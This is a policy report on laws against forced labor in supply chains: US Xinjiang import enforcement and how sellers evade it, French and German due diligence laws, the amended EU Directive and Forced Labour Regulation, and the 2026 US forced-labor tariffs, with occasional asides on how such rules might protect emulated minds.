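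Companies seem to respond to enforcement more than to publicity. In 2022 researchers linked a Chinese parts maker in a German carmaker's supply chain to forced labor. The carmaker reported the problem to CBP only after the task force put the parts maker on the Entity List in December 2023. A decline in enforcement therefore does more harm than the detention figures suggest. Murphy told The Capitol Forum that companies had noticed the decline in 2025 and were moving staff from forced-labor compliance to tariffs.

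Deterrence probably explains part of the fall in solar detentions, since manufacturers had spent years rebuilding their supply chains. But the number of stops fell below 200 in May, jumped to 549 in June and fell again in July. Supply chains do not change that fast, so these swings more likely reflect what customs officers were working on or when importers shipped. Lawmakers from both parties were still concerned about enforcement in September 2026, when they cited reports of falling detentions in high-risk sectors in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Chris Smith.

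CBP could settle much of this argument by testing a random sample of imports and publishing the results. The dashboard covers only shipments that the agency chose to stop, so a low count can mean either that few barred goods arrived or that officers seldom looked for them.

### Hiding where goods come from

Axios' *Lawmakers call for more transparency on Xinjiang imports* (2023) notes media reports from 2022 that Xinjiang was still exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of products despite the new law. The research institute RAND found that direct imports from the region had dropped steeply by early 2023, but that American companies remained heavily exposed to firms with ties to Xinjiang among their suppliers' suppliers.

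Goods can reach the United States *through third countries*. Most of the solar shipments that CBP stopped came from Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. The presumption still covers those panels if their silicon came from Xinjiang, but every extra country adds companies whose records the importer and CBP must obtain. Some sellers do little in the third country besides relabel the goods. According to IANS's *US senator urges Trump administration to crackdown on illegal Chinese transshipment*, congressional investigators accused the auto-parts maker Qingdao Sunsong of sending US-bound products through Thailand for limited processing. That case was about tariffs, but the same routing would also hide a part's origin from officers looking for forced labor.

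A processor can hide the origin of Xinjiang material by *blending* it with material from elsewhere and selling the mixture under the second source's papers. Labels can also conceal an ingredient's origin, as the BBC's reporting on "Italian" tomato paste showed. An undercover reporter documented that an Italian supplier, whose products were on sale at major British retailers, had bought tomatoes from a Xinjiang company. More recently, tests suggested that some Labubu dolls, a popular collectible toy, contained Xinjiang cotton, according to IANS's *US lawmakers escalate pressure on DHS over Xinjiang-linked forced‑labour imports* (2026). Blending also causes trouble for honest importers. For example, battery suppliers often pool minerals from several mines, so a buyer may be unable to link a shipment to a particular mine.

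Until 2025, sellers could also use *small parcels*. The de minimis exemption let packages worth less than $800 enter tariff-free and with much less paperwork. The Capitol Forum reports that importers used it to bring in goods made with forced labor. The government ended the exemption for China and Hong Kong on May 2, 2025, and for all other countries on August 29. Roughly a million shipments a day then needed extra processing. In theory, detentions should have increased, because officers could see more about what each parcel contained. The Capitol Forum saw no increase by September, though two weeks was too short to judge the effect of extending the change to all countries.

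### Keeping a clean supply for the American market

A seller does not have to deceive anyone if it can supply American customers from a different source. This is *split production*, and the solar industry is the clearest case. Solar cells are made from refined silicon called polysilicon. According to the market analysts Bernreuter Research, whose findings CSIS summarizes, the leading Chinese panel makers set up separate lines that use non-Chinese polysilicon for panels bound for the United States. Their other lines can keep using polysilicon from Xinjiang.

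The Act may still have reduced demand for Xinjiang polysilicon. The region's share of world production capacity fell from about 41 percent in 2021 to 24.8 percent by mid-2025. But one stage earlier in production, Xinjiang's share of China's metallurgical-grade silicon rose to 53 percent. CBP requires records back to the raw material, but CSIS finds that this earlier stage remains hard to trace. A supply chain that avoids Xinjiang polysilicon could still use silicon from the region.

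The German carmaker did the same thing on a smaller scale. With CBP's permission, it kept its cars at American ports while it replaced the offending part. This made those cars legal to import, but did not by itself require the company to drop the supplier for cars sold elsewhere.

Some Chinese companies have instead *changed the ownership* of their operations by selling factories in Xinjiang or dissolving subsidiaries on the Entity List. According to CSIS, some of those factories kept running under new owners or new names, and some continued to supply the companies that had sold them. A list of company names therefore needs constant updating.

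Others *move workers out of Xinjiang*. State labor-transfer programs place Uyghurs in factories elsewhere in China, where the presumption for goods from Xinjiang does not apply. The task force addresses this through a separate part of the Entity List, for firms that work with Xinjiang's government to recruit or transport members of persecuted groups. Four of the firms added in August 2026 are in that part, including Zhengzhou Synear, a frozen-dumpling maker in Henan province in central China. *US blacklisting of 43 Chinese firms under so-called ‘forced labor’ pretext*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported ridicule of the idea that dumplings were a forced-labor problem, and China's commerce ministry called the listings groundless. But the allegation is about where the workers came from and how they were recruited, not what the factory makes or where it is.

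An emulation would be easier to move than a factory worker, because its owner could send it as data to a computer in a country with a good reputation and still control how it was treated. A ban only on work done in lax countries would miss that emulation unless the banning state also blacklisted owners.

Finally, sellers can offer barred goods to buyers elsewhere, which is called *trade diversion*. In a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 45 percent of companies that had a shipment stopped said they had re-exported it, as the Act allows. Exports from Xinjiang have also risen, according to Chinese statistics, and airlines have added cargo routes from the region to Britain and the European Union. CSIS suggests that CBP should at least warn friendly governments when it knows that a refused shipment is going to their countries.

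### How customs checks where goods come from

CBP relies first on documents. In high-risk industries, officers expect more than basic invoices. They want a list of every material in the product, a chart of the processing steps, and the name and location of the company responsible for each step. They also check whether a supplier has ever bought from a listed firm. CBP's early investigators had experience with counterfeits and tariff evasion, where sellers also conceal origins. They began with products already known to come from Xinjiang, such as cotton and tomatoes.

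Isotope tests can help show where cotton or tomatoes grew because the proportions of certain isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of the same element) vary with local water and soil. CBP has opened laboratories for this work in Savannah, Los Angeles and New York. Its 2026 guidance says it may also use the tests to assess the risk that someone has blended materials from several places.

The public dashboard is little help in judging how accurate these tests are. Users can sort shipments by industry, country and outcome, but they can't see how often a test contradicted an importer's documents. The closest figure to a hit rate is the share of stopped shipments that CBP denied, which was 62 percent from October 2024 to April 2026. That share includes shipments with incomplete paperwork as well as those with proven links to Xinjiang, and it leaves out barred goods that officers never stopped.

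Trade data can show where to look for evasion. Senator Bernie Moreno cited a $112 billion gap in 2025 between what China reported exporting to the United States and what CBP recorded as arriving, and he suspects tariff fraud. A gap that large deserves investigation, but investigators can't tell from it alone which shipments were mislabeled or whether any involved forced labor.

CBP depends heavily on outside researchers, who trace individual companies through shipping records, annual reports and Chinese state media. Their work is getting harder because many Chinese companies have stopped naming their customers and suppliers, and the US government has cut most of the funding for this kind of research. In July 2025 the State Department also dismissed roughly 80 percent of the staff in its human rights bureau.

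### Why audits did not work in Xinjiang

Before the Act, companies that worried about forced labor mostly relied on their own policies and on social audits. In a social audit, an outside inspector visits a supplier, reads its employment records, interviews its workers and reports any abuse. The customer then presses the supplier to correct it.

Audits depend on workers being able to speak freely. CSIS concludes that state coercion in Xinjiang makes free interviews with Uyghurs impossible. A worker who told an inspector she could not refuse her job would be accusing the government that placed her there, so a clean audit would be weak evidence that she was free.

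Even an accurate audit would not have solved the problem, because a factory manager in Xinjiang cannot abolish a state labor program the way the bicycle maker Giant could stop charging its workers recruitment fees. Some companies operating in China have refused to take part in the transfers, but admitting it is risky. In 2021 China threatened companies that had said they would stop buying from Xinjiang. Most companies operating there then stopped publishing statements about their ethical commitments or changes of supplier, so buyers lost another source of information.

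Researchers found links to Uyghur forced labor in the supply chains of many firms that had "zero tolerance" policies. Congress decided to presume that all goods from Xinjiang were made with forced labor, partly because neither inspections nor pressure on individual factories had worked.

For emulations, much would depend on why a jurisdiction failed to protect them. If its government neglected them, an owner who wanted foreign customers could let inspectors in and fix the problems they found. If the government ran the abuse or profited from it, the owner might not be free to do either, and inspectors would hear only from emulations the government allowed to speak.

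## What do European due diligence laws require of companies?

European due diligence laws regulate the companies that buy goods, whereas US import bans stop the goods at the port. A company can do everything a due diligence law requires and still fail to find or stop abuse at a supplier, so the abuse is not in itself a breach.

France passed a due diligence law in 2017 and Germany in 2021. The European Union adopted the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024 and cut it back in February 2026, before any company had to comply. The Directive will apply from July 26, 2029, to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and annual worldwide sales above €1.5 billion.

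### The duty, followed through one supplier

Suppose a European company that equips hospitals buys rubber gloves from a factory in Malaysia. The factory employs 2,000 people, many of them migrants who borrowed money to pay a recruiter. All three laws would take the company through roughly the same steps:

1. It maps its suppliers: the factory, the brokers who recruit for it and, where the law reaches that far, the plantations that grow the latex.
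2. It ranks the risks by how severe and how likely they are. Confiscated passports and recruitment debts would come above an occasional late payment of overtime.
3. It tries to prevent the abuse or end it. It could write a ban on recruitment fees into the contract, set a deadline for repaying the workers, and pay more per box so that the factory can afford to.
4. It opens a complaints channel that the glove workers can use, and follows up what they say.
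5. It reports on what it found and did, and checks whether the measures worked.

If a factory won't change, the amended Directive requires the company, as a last resort, to suspend its orders while it keeps pressing for a solution. Before suspending them, the company must consider whether suspension would do clearly more harm than the abuse. If it would make the factory collapse and leave 2,000 migrants with debts and no wages, the company may go on buying, as long as it can justify the decision to the regulator.

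A due diligence law also covers purchases that an import ban misses, because it applies to a company's supply chain wherever the goods are sold. The German carmaker that replaced a part to get its cars through American customs would also have to address forced-labor concerns about that part's supplier for cars sold elsewhere. Competitors outside the law's scope could still buy the part.

### France: a plan that claimants can take to court

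The French law covers companies with more than 5,000 employees in France or more than 10,000 worldwide, according to Flichy Grangé's *Groundbreaking ruling on France's Duty of Vigilance law* (2026). Each must publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" that covers itself, its subsidiaries, and the subcontractors and suppliers with which it has an established business relationship. The statute names no tier at which the duty stops, but a supplier's supplier often has no direct dealings with the French company, so lawyers can argue about how far down the supply chain the plan must go.

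No regulator enforces the French law. A union, an association or another party with a legitimate interest can send a company formal notice and, if the company has not complied after three months, ask a court to order compliance. The court can add a penalty for each day of delay. People who have suffered harm can also sue for damages, but they must show that proper vigilance would have prevented the harm. Parliament also approved fines of up to €10 million for a deficient plan, but the Constitutional Council struck them down in 2017 because the law defined the offense too vaguely.

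Disputes over which court had jurisdiction delayed the first cases. Every company sued in the civil courts argued that the claim belonged in a commercial court, where the judges come from business and have no expertise in human rights. Courts disagreed until Parliament assigned all such cases to the Paris Judicial Court.

That court gave its first judgment on the merits on December 5, 2023, more than six years after the law passed. It assessed whether the measures in the postal company La Poste's plan were effective, not only whether a plan existed (Latham & Watkins, 2024). It found the plan inadequate and ordered La Poste to draw up a risk map precise enough to guide its checks on subcontractors. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the ruling on June 17, 2025, according to the title of the journal article *Devoir de vigilance*.

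A French court first awarded damages under the Duty of Vigilance Law on March 12, 2026, against the parent company of the cosmetics group Yves Rocher. Its Turkish subsidiary had dismissed 132 union members between March and September 2018, according to Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026). The claimants say, in an account published by World March of Women (2026), that the workers had joined the union Petrol-Is to end terrible conditions, discrimination against women and sexual violence. After strikes and lawsuits in Turkey, the parent company carried out an internal audit, which led to a settlement with 72 employees.

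The union, two French associations and 81 former employees sued the parent company in Paris on March 23, 2022 (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2026). The decision came four years later, almost eight years after the first dismissals. The court held the parent liable for its subsidiary's violations of trade union rights. According to Gibson Dunn's *France* (2026), this is the first time a French company has had to pay damages under the law for the conduct of a foreign subsidiary.

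The court ruled most of the former employees' claims inadmissible because of the 2019 settlement with the subsidiary, and Clifford Chance call the compensation "very limited". A settlement abroad can therefore defeat a claim in Paris against the parent company. This would be a serious weakness in a law protecting emulations, since an owner who can punish or delete an emulation could presumably get it to sign a settlement.

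On June 25, 2026, the court ruled in a climate case that the oil company TotalEnergies must address emissions from customers' use of its products in its vigilance plan, according to Verfassungsblog's *Corporate Duty of Vigilance in Climate Litigation* (2026). TotalEnergies has six months to revise the plan but has appealed, according to Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026). The case did not concern labor, but the court was again willing to decide what a plan must contain.

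### Germany: a regulator with the power to fine

Germany's supply chain act took effect at the start of 2023 and now applies to companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country. According to KPMG Law, it covers abuses including child and forced labor, unsafe workplaces, unequal treatment and violations of the right to form a union.

The duty is strongest for a company's own operations and its direct suppliers. A company has to investigate an indirect supplier only when it has concrete signs of abuse there. In the glove example, the factory is a direct supplier and the latex plantation is an indirect one. If the company bought its gloves through an importer, the factory would also be an indirect supplier, so the company could wait for concrete signs of abuse before investigating it.

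The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) enforces the act. It can inspect companies, order them to correct failings and fine them. For the largest companies, the maximum fine is 2 percent of average worldwide turnover, or €30 million for a company with turnover of €1.5 billion. Workers can complain to BAFA, but the act gives them no new right to sue for damages.

### What Germany has cut back

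In September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to weaken the act until the EU rules replace it. Companies would keep their due diligence duties but would no longer have to report on them, and BAFA could fine only serious breaches, according to the Bundestag's *Plenum berät über Vorlagen zum Lieferkettengesetz*. The breaches still punishable would mainly be failing to prevent or remedy human rights abuses and not having a proper complaints procedure, according to R&W (2025).

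Parliament first debated the bill on January 16, 2026, and had not voted on it by August 19, according to ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*. The government had already put much of it into practice. On September 26, 2025, the economy ministry told BAFA to pursue only "serious" violations, and in November BAFA switched off the online form companies used to submit their reports (Taylor Wessing, *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change*, 2026). The ministry also told BAFA to drop fine proceedings over breaches that the bill would no longer punish, according to Koch's *Lieferketten*, an opinion article strongly opposed to the cutbacks.

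BAFA has also been short of staff. Its supply-chain department should have 101 posts, but the ministry admitted to ZDFheute that only 83 were filled and that just 38 of those were for supply-chain checks. Two people were running the department's eight units. In an internal letter, the ministry welcomed BAFA's use of the department's staff for other work. At about the same time, the taz article *Pflichten für Unternehmen* (van Rinsum, 2026) reported staff shortages and instructions from above.

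BAFA planned about 1,100 risk-based checks for 2025 but opened 308, according to a July 2026 government reply that Koch cites. The ministry's instruction probably explains only part of the shortfall, because it came when the year was nearly three-quarters over.

Koch adds that in 2026 BAFA gave new checks of this kind lower priority than cases that start with a tip or a formal request. BAFA therefore depends more on somebody noticing, documenting and reporting an abuse. Koch asks how a seven-year-old enslaved in a Congolese cobalt mine is supposed to write a legally sound complaint. An emulation cut off from outsiders would have the same difficulty.

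The largest cut has not yet taken effect. In July 2026 the governing coalition agreed to adopt the EU's new size thresholds, which would leave about 150 German companies under the law, roughly a tenth of those it once covered, according to taz's *Reformpaket der Koalition*. The aid organization Misereor estimates that 120 would remain, compared with 2,700 under the Directive's original thresholds, according to Haufe's *Änderungen an der CSDDD durch das Omnibus-Paket*.

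Campaigners commissioned a legal opinion that calls this reduction unlawful, because a clause in the Directive states that the Directive is not a reason to lower existing protection. That argument looks weak now because the amended Directive adds that the clause does not stop governments from adjusting their own due diligence laws, "in particular their scope", to match the Directive.

### The EU Directive before and after its amendment

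A directive binds governments, which must then write it into national law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) is the official amending text, part of a package that the EU describes as simplification. Many guides still give the old figures. Clifford Chance (2026) compares the old and new size thresholds, and the table adds the other main changes.

| | 2024 text | As amended in February 2026 |
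|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion worldwide turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | More than €450 million turnover in the EU | More than €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Deadline for national laws | July 2026 | July 26, 2028 |
| Companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 | From July 26, 2029 |
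| Last resort with a supplier | End the relationship if the abuse is severe | Suspend it |
| Routine review of measures | Every year | At least every five years |
| Maximum fine | At least 5 percent of worldwide turnover | 3 percent of worldwide turnover |
| Civil liability | EU-wide rule | Left to national law |

Annual reporting starts slightly later than the other duties, for financial years beginning in 2030. Separate thresholds apply to franchise businesses. The Commission must report by July 2031 on whether to restore the lower size thresholds and whether to add companies in high-risk sectors.

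Under the official text of the amended Directive, a company must first survey its whole chain for the areas where abuse is most likely and most severe, and then investigate those areas in depth. It may put direct partners first only where the risks are equally likely or equally severe. For example, a glove buyer must investigate the latex plantation if the worst risk is there. This goes further than Haufe's reading, which limits systematic checks to direct business partners, as in the German act.

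The amendment limits what the company can ask. For the first survey, the company has to rely on reasonably available information, which generally rules out questioning suppliers. Because the glove factory has fewer than 5,000 employees, the company may question it during the in-depth stage only if it can't reasonably get the answers elsewhere. A company that takes appropriate measures and still misses an abuse faces no penalty.

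These limits matter most where abuse leaves no public trace. Journalists and campaigners have written extensively about glove factories, but people outside a closed data center might not know how its emulations live. The Directive partly makes up for this by treating weak law enforcement in a country as a risk factor, so a lax jurisdiction could attract scrutiny even without reports of abuse. But routine reviews can be five years apart, which would be 5,000 years for an emulation running at the thousandfold speed Hanson suggests. The company has to review sooner if it has reason to think its measures have stopped working, but it would need someone to bring it evidence of that.

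Each member state must appoint at least one authority that can demand information, investigate and impose penalties. For a company with sales of €1.5 billion, the new maximum fine is €45 million. Under the 2024 text, governments would have had to set the maximum for the same company at €75 million or more.

The change to civil liability may matter more to workers. The 2024 text made a company liable across the EU if it caused harm by intentionally or negligently failing in its duty to prevent or end abuse. The amendment deletes that rule, so each country's law decides whether a company is liable. If it is, the victim has a right to full compensation. The EU also dropped a requirement for member states to let unions and campaign groups bring claims on victims' behalf, although national laws may still allow it.

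A more technical deletion could be just as important. EU courts usually decide claims for damages under the law of the country where the harm occurred. The 2024 text required member states to make their own liability rules apply even then, but this is now optional. A glove worker who sued in Europe might therefore have to rely on Malaysian law. An emulation's claim could fail at once if the harm occurred in a lax jurisdiction, because the local law might not recognize that anyone had been harmed.

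Member states can't add stricter versions of the Directive's core steps, but they may pass narrower rules for specific products, services or situations. A government that wanted a due diligence law for emulated work could try to use that exception, but it would have to keep the law narrow because the exception doesn't cover due diligence rules for an entire sector.

### Do these laws produce anything but paperwork?

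Germany's far-right AfD wants to abolish the country's supply chain act. It argues in a parliamentary motion that risk analyses and complaints systems tie up companies' staff without improving human rights as much as intended, and that the resulting closures and layoffs hurt the countries concerned. The employer-funded German Economic Institute is less critical. In iwd's *Vereinfachtes Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung* (2025), it welcomes the EU's cuts but warns that even the weakened Directive could make European companies less competitive and reduce imports from developing countries.

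The complaint about paperwork has some basis in how the laws work. A company complies by taking appropriate measures, whether or not the abuse stops, so it has good reason to document its efforts. It can easily file a questionnaire sent to the glove factory as proof of effort, even if the factory keeps the workers' passports.

Supporters reply that companies have changed what they do. According to taz, BAFA judged that most companies had started working on the requirements, and human rights groups say the act led some to talk to trade unions for the first time. BAFA and these groups both have an interest in saying so, and talking to a union does not by itself give workers better pay or the freedom to quit.

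The French judgments are better evidence because in each one a court forced a company to do something it had resisted. But La Poste and TotalEnergies have to produce better plans, which are still documents. Only the Yves Rocher judgment awarded money to workers, and most of the former employees who sued got nothing.

Company documents can still help claimants. Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, notes that the court used TotalEnergies' own disclosures in its decision, and tells clients to keep their vigilance plans, sustainability reports and public commitments consistent with one another. The German bill would abolish the act's reports, which would reduce the burden on companies but also remove a source of evidence. If the aim were only to reduce paperwork, the government could have cut the reports and kept the inspectors. In the January debate, a Left party member said the act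 would become a toothless tiger without most of its penalties, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Bundestagsdebatte* (2026). A junior minister from the Social Democrats defended the bill as making the act simpler for business.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaign group, calls the amendments to the EU law a "massive rollback" but still considers what remains a landmark for corporate accountability. That judgment will be hard to test before 2029.

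None of the three French rulings made a company compensate workers at an independent supplier abroad. Yves Rocher's parent company controlled the Turkish business that dismissed the union members, and could have given it orders. A bank that bought bookkeeping from an unrelated data center could influence it only through their contract and by threatening to switch suppliers.

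## How have import bans spread to other countries?

The European Union has adopted an import ban alongside its due diligence directive, but the ban will not apply until December 14, 2027. Canada and Mexico have bans because they promised them to the United States in a trade agreement. In July 2026, the Office of the US Trade Representative put tariffs on 60 trading partners because it judged that none of them effectively enforced a ban. Some governments had reacted to the threat of tariffs within weeks by passing bans or preparing to.

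### What the EU will ban

The European Union's Forced Labour Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2024/3015* (2024), bans companies from selling a product in the EU if any stage of making it involved forced labor. It uses the International Labour Organization's definition of forced labor. As in the United States, forced labor on a single component is enough to ban the whole product.

Unlike the American ban, the EU ban also covers goods made at home, and it forbids companies to export barred products. If American customs detains a shipment, the importer can usually send it to another country. Under an EU decision, companies would have to recycle the goods or make them unusable, or give them to charity if they are perishable. These rules stop companies from diverting barred goods through Europe, though the factory could still sell directly to buyers elsewhere.

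The Regulation applies to every company active in the EU, whatever its turnover or number of employees (Jones Day, *EU Forced Labor Guidelines*, 2026). A two-person firm that imports rubber gloves is far too small for the due diligence directive, but the authorities could still order it to withdraw its gloves. The Regulation does not oblige the firm to investigate its suppliers, but an investigator will normally start by asking what it has done about forced labor, and a good enough answer can end the case. This is closer to a strong incentive than to the disguised due diligence mandate that Jones Day asks about, because a firm that never checks its suppliers breaks no rule unless its products were made with forced labor.

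### How an EU investigation will run

At the end of June 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on the EU Forced Labour Regulation that cover investigations, penalties and due diligence, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on the EU Forced Labour Regulation* (2026). The final version appeared unchanged in the EU's official journal on September 3, according to Linklaters' *EU Forced Labour Regulation* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, so the Regulation itself determines the procedure.

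Suppose a campaign group learns that a glove factory in Malaysia is holding its workers' passports:

1. The group submits its evidence to a central EU contact point. The Commission takes the case because the suspected abuse is outside the EU. (National authorities handle suspected abuse on their own territory.)
2. The Commission asks the importers, and the factory if necessary, what they have done to find and stop forced labor. Importers have 30 working days to reply.
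3. Within another 30 working days, the Commission decides whether it has a "substantiated concern", meaning verifiable grounds to suspect that forced labor is likely. If the companies have already dealt with the problem, it goes no further.
4. Otherwise it opens an investigation. It can demand documents and interview anyone who agrees to talk. It can inspect the factory only if the companies consent and the Malaysian government does not object.
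5. It tries to reach a decision within nine months. If it establishes forced labor, it bans the gloves and orders the companies to withdraw those already on sale.

The whole process would take about a year, and the companies would then have at least 30 working days to comply. They could keep selling the gloves in the meantime, because European customs officers stop only products that a decision has already banned. CBP, by contrast, detains goods first and lets the importer argue afterwards. The EU rules also impose no fine for having sold the gloves, and companies risk a penalty, set by each member state, only if they disobey the decision.

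A company that has ended the abuse can ask for a review at any time, and the Commission must answer within 30 working days. CBP has taken 29 months on average, although producers presumably spent some of that time making changes.

### Who has to prove forced labor in Europe

European authorities bear the burden of proof, whereas the Uyghur Act places it on the importer. If the authorities cannot establish that forced labor went into a product, they must close the case.

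The Regulation requires the Commission to publish a database of regions and products with a high risk of forced labor, including industries with reliable evidence of state-imposed forced labor. The database resembles the American approach to Xinjiang, but it only helps officials decide where to investigate. It does not shift the burden of proof and cannot name companies.

This would make the ban very hard to use against a government that hides abuse if the Regulation had no provision for obstruction, but it does. If a company or public authority refuses to answer without good reason, misleads investigators or otherwise impedes them, the Commission may decide based on "any other facts available", which might include shipping records or the testimony of workers who have left. A government that answered letters but kept inspectors out might not count as obstructing, since inspections abroad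 require consent.

A rule like this could help protect emulations. If an authority always had to prove mistreatment, an owner who let nobody into the data center would be fairly safe from enforcement. Under the EU rule, if the owner refused to answer, the authority could decide without him. It would still need some facts, though, and a closed data center might leave it with none.

### The bans in Canada and Mexico

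Canada and Mexico committed to import bans in the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), and both now have one. USTR (2026) found in June that neither country enforced its ban effectively. The announcement doesn't include the number of shipments either country has stopped, so readers can't judge from it how far enforcement falls short.

USTR's standard is also loose. A country fails if it is "deficient in compelling observance" of its ban, according to passages quoted in *The Section 301 Forced Labor Import Ban Report* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2026), a critique of USTR's findings. USTR lists eight elements that help it judge whether a country has the tools to enforce a ban. The first is a legal definition of forced labor grounded in international law, which a country could have without ever stopping a shipment.

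### The tariffs of July 2026

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) respond to foreign practices that are unreasonable and burden American commerce. On March 12, 2026, USTR opened investigations into 60 economies, counting the EU as one. In June, it concluded that 54 had no ban on imports made with forced labor and that the other six (Canada, Ecuador, the EU, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan) had a ban but did not effectively enforce it. The EU's ban was still eighteen months from taking effect. Rules of the Chain's *The USTR Section 301 Forced Labor Investigation* reports reactions from the EU that the findings were "unjustified" and "absurd".

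The tariffs took effect on July 24. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Forced Labor, Meet Section 301* (2026) lists the rates, and the last column below shows them applied to a product with a normal duty of 4 percent.

| Trading partners | Tariff | Total duty on the example |
|---|---|---|
| 17 partners, including Canada, Mexico, India, Indonesia and the United Kingdom | 10% on top of the normal duty | 14% |
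| EU and Taiwan | Enough to bring the total to 10% | 10% |
| Japan, South Korea and Switzerland | Enough to bring the total to 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 38 partners, including China, Vietnam and Australia | 12.5% on top of the normal duty | 16.5% |

The lower rate applies to partners that have a ban, have promised one in a trade deal, or took steps toward one after USTR proposed the tariffs in June. The five partners in the middle rows have trade arrangements with the United States that limit the total.

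The rate depends on the country, not on how the workers who made a product were treated. A Norwegian factory whose staff are free and well paid faces the same 12.5 percent as one that uses forced labor, and can only lobby its government to change it. The factory that uses forced labor gains nothing by stopping, whereas an ordinary withhold release order at least gives the producer a reason to change.

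Many goods are exempt:

- Canadian and Mexican goods that enter duty-free under the USMCA
- goods already subject to national security tariffs, such as steel, cars and semiconductors
- certain textiles from Central America and the Dominican Republic
- civil aircraft and many pharmaceuticals
- raw materials and other products that the United States can't readily get elsewhere

The U.S. Trade Representative added 471 tariff categories to the exemptions after public comment. They include unflavored instant coffee, according to Wiley's *New Forced Labor Tariffs Imposed on 60 U.S. Trading Partners* (2026). The tariffs therefore put no pressure on a country through products that Americans would find hard to replace. Customs and Border Protection can still bar coffee picked by forced labor, so the exemptions do not revive the exception that Congress repealed in 2016.

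The USMCA exemption also weakens the penalty for Canada and Mexico. According to USTR, both governments broke a promise to enforce a ban, yet the 10 percent tariff does not apply to goods that qualify for duty-free treatment.

### Promises, new bans and a lawsuit

The US government had already been asking for bans in its Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, bilateral deals that offer lower tariffs in return for commitments. Ten partners have agreed in these deals to adopt a ban, according to USTR's fact sheet on the tariffs. The Alliance to End Slavery and Trafficking (ATEST), a coalition of anti-trafficking groups, praised the labor provisions in the agreements with Indonesia, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Argentina, Bangladesh and Taiwan.

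USTR adds that other countries enacted bans "in recent weeks" in response to its investigations, but does not name them. They may be Honduras, India, Jordan, Sri Lanka, and Trinidad and Tobago, judging by the proposed and final rates in Holland & Knight's *And the (Tariff) Beat Goes On* (2026). These countries faced a 12.5 percent rate under the June proposal but got 10 percent in July, presumably because they had passed a ban or taken steps toward one in the seven weeks between.

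Importers sued on the day the tariffs took effect. The challengers include the spice company Burlap & Barrel and the watch seller Collective Horology (News From The States, *Trump used impossible foreign labor standards as tariff workaround, small businesses say*, 2026). They argue that USTR did not properly make its case against dozens of countries. The Court of International Trade heard the challenge on September 30. By then, 25 Democratic-led states were also arguing that the tariffs exceeded the president's authority (Knauth, *US trade court probes Trump's 'forced labor' tariffs*, 2026).

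The government held hearings and took public comments, and Holland & Knight thinks it met the statute's procedural requirements. The businesses are challenging the substance of the decision, and told the court on October 21 that the report behind the tariffs did not meet the legal requirements (Moroses, 2026, *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court*). The tariffs were still in force in early December, according to Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity* (2026). The president's order is meant to keep the other tariffs in place if the court strikes down the tariff on one country.

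### Are the tariffs meant to spread the ban?

USTR's argument for the tariffs starts from trade diversion, a real weakness of the American ban. Goods refused by the United States can be sold in other markets, where they undercut honest producers, and more bans would leave fewer places to sell them. Newton (2026), in *From condemnation to consequences on forced labor*, defends the tariffs as a shift from condemning forced labor to imposing consequences that might change behavior. The five countries that moved to the lower tariff rate and the ten promises in trade deals are the best evidence for this view.

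Critics think the tariffs mainly replace older ones that had lost their legal basis. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use an emergency powers law to impose tariffs. He replaced those tariffs with a 10 percent global tariff under a different law, which limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them. In May a trade court ruled the global tariff unlawful too, but an appeals court suspended that ruling (The Procurement Lawyer, *IEEPA Tariffs Struck Down, Replacement Tariffs Expired*, 2026).

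The forced-labor tariffs began when the 150 days ran out. Holland & Knight reports that officials wanted to avoid a "tariff holiday". ArentFox Schiff's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Tariffs on 60 Economies* says the investigations were widely expected to produce replacement tariffs. In *Linking Forced Labor to Trade Competition*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights welcomes the attention to forced labor as a trade issue but thinks the investigations will more likely serve as a pretext for bringing back the old tariffs.

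However, the idea for the investigations seems to predate the Supreme Court's ruling. Officials had discussed them for months before they opened, according to *The Section 301 Surge Continues* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2026). This is weak evidence, because the administration could have been preparing for a defeat.

The blog's later critique disputes USTR's evidence. USTR's argument requires both that CBP's enforcement is effective, so that American companies bear costs their foreign rivals avoid, and that forced-labor goods are reaching the American market in harmful quantities. These claims are in tension but can both be true, since a ban can raise costs for careful importers while other importers' goods still get through. The critique is stronger on the size of the cost. USTR cites RAND for its claim that checking suppliers costs American companies the equivalent of a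 2.5 percent tariff, but RAND had estimated how much the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act reduced trade overall.

The rates seem to be the strongest evidence for the critics. Before July 24, the global tariff was 10 percent. A country that then adopted a ban still paid 10 percent on most covered goods, and one that did nothing paid 12.5 percent. If the purpose were only to spread bans, USTR could have charged nothing to countries that adopted one, or given them time to show that they would enforce it. A wish to keep revenue and protection explains the 10 percent floor better. The pressure can still work, because a government deciding whether to pass a ban will care about the tariff whatever Washington's motives are.

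### Why adopting a ban is easier than enforcing one

For a country that sells $100 million of covered goods to the United States each year, a tariff cut from 12.5 to 10 percent reduces the annual tariff bill by $2.5 million. To get the cut, the government has to pass a ban that USTR regards as potentially effective, or promise one in a trade deal. According to Holland & Knight, the remaining 10 percent is removed only if USTR finds that the country effectively enforces its ban. That would reduce the bill by another $10 million, so on paper the reward for enforcing a ban is four times the reward for adopting one.

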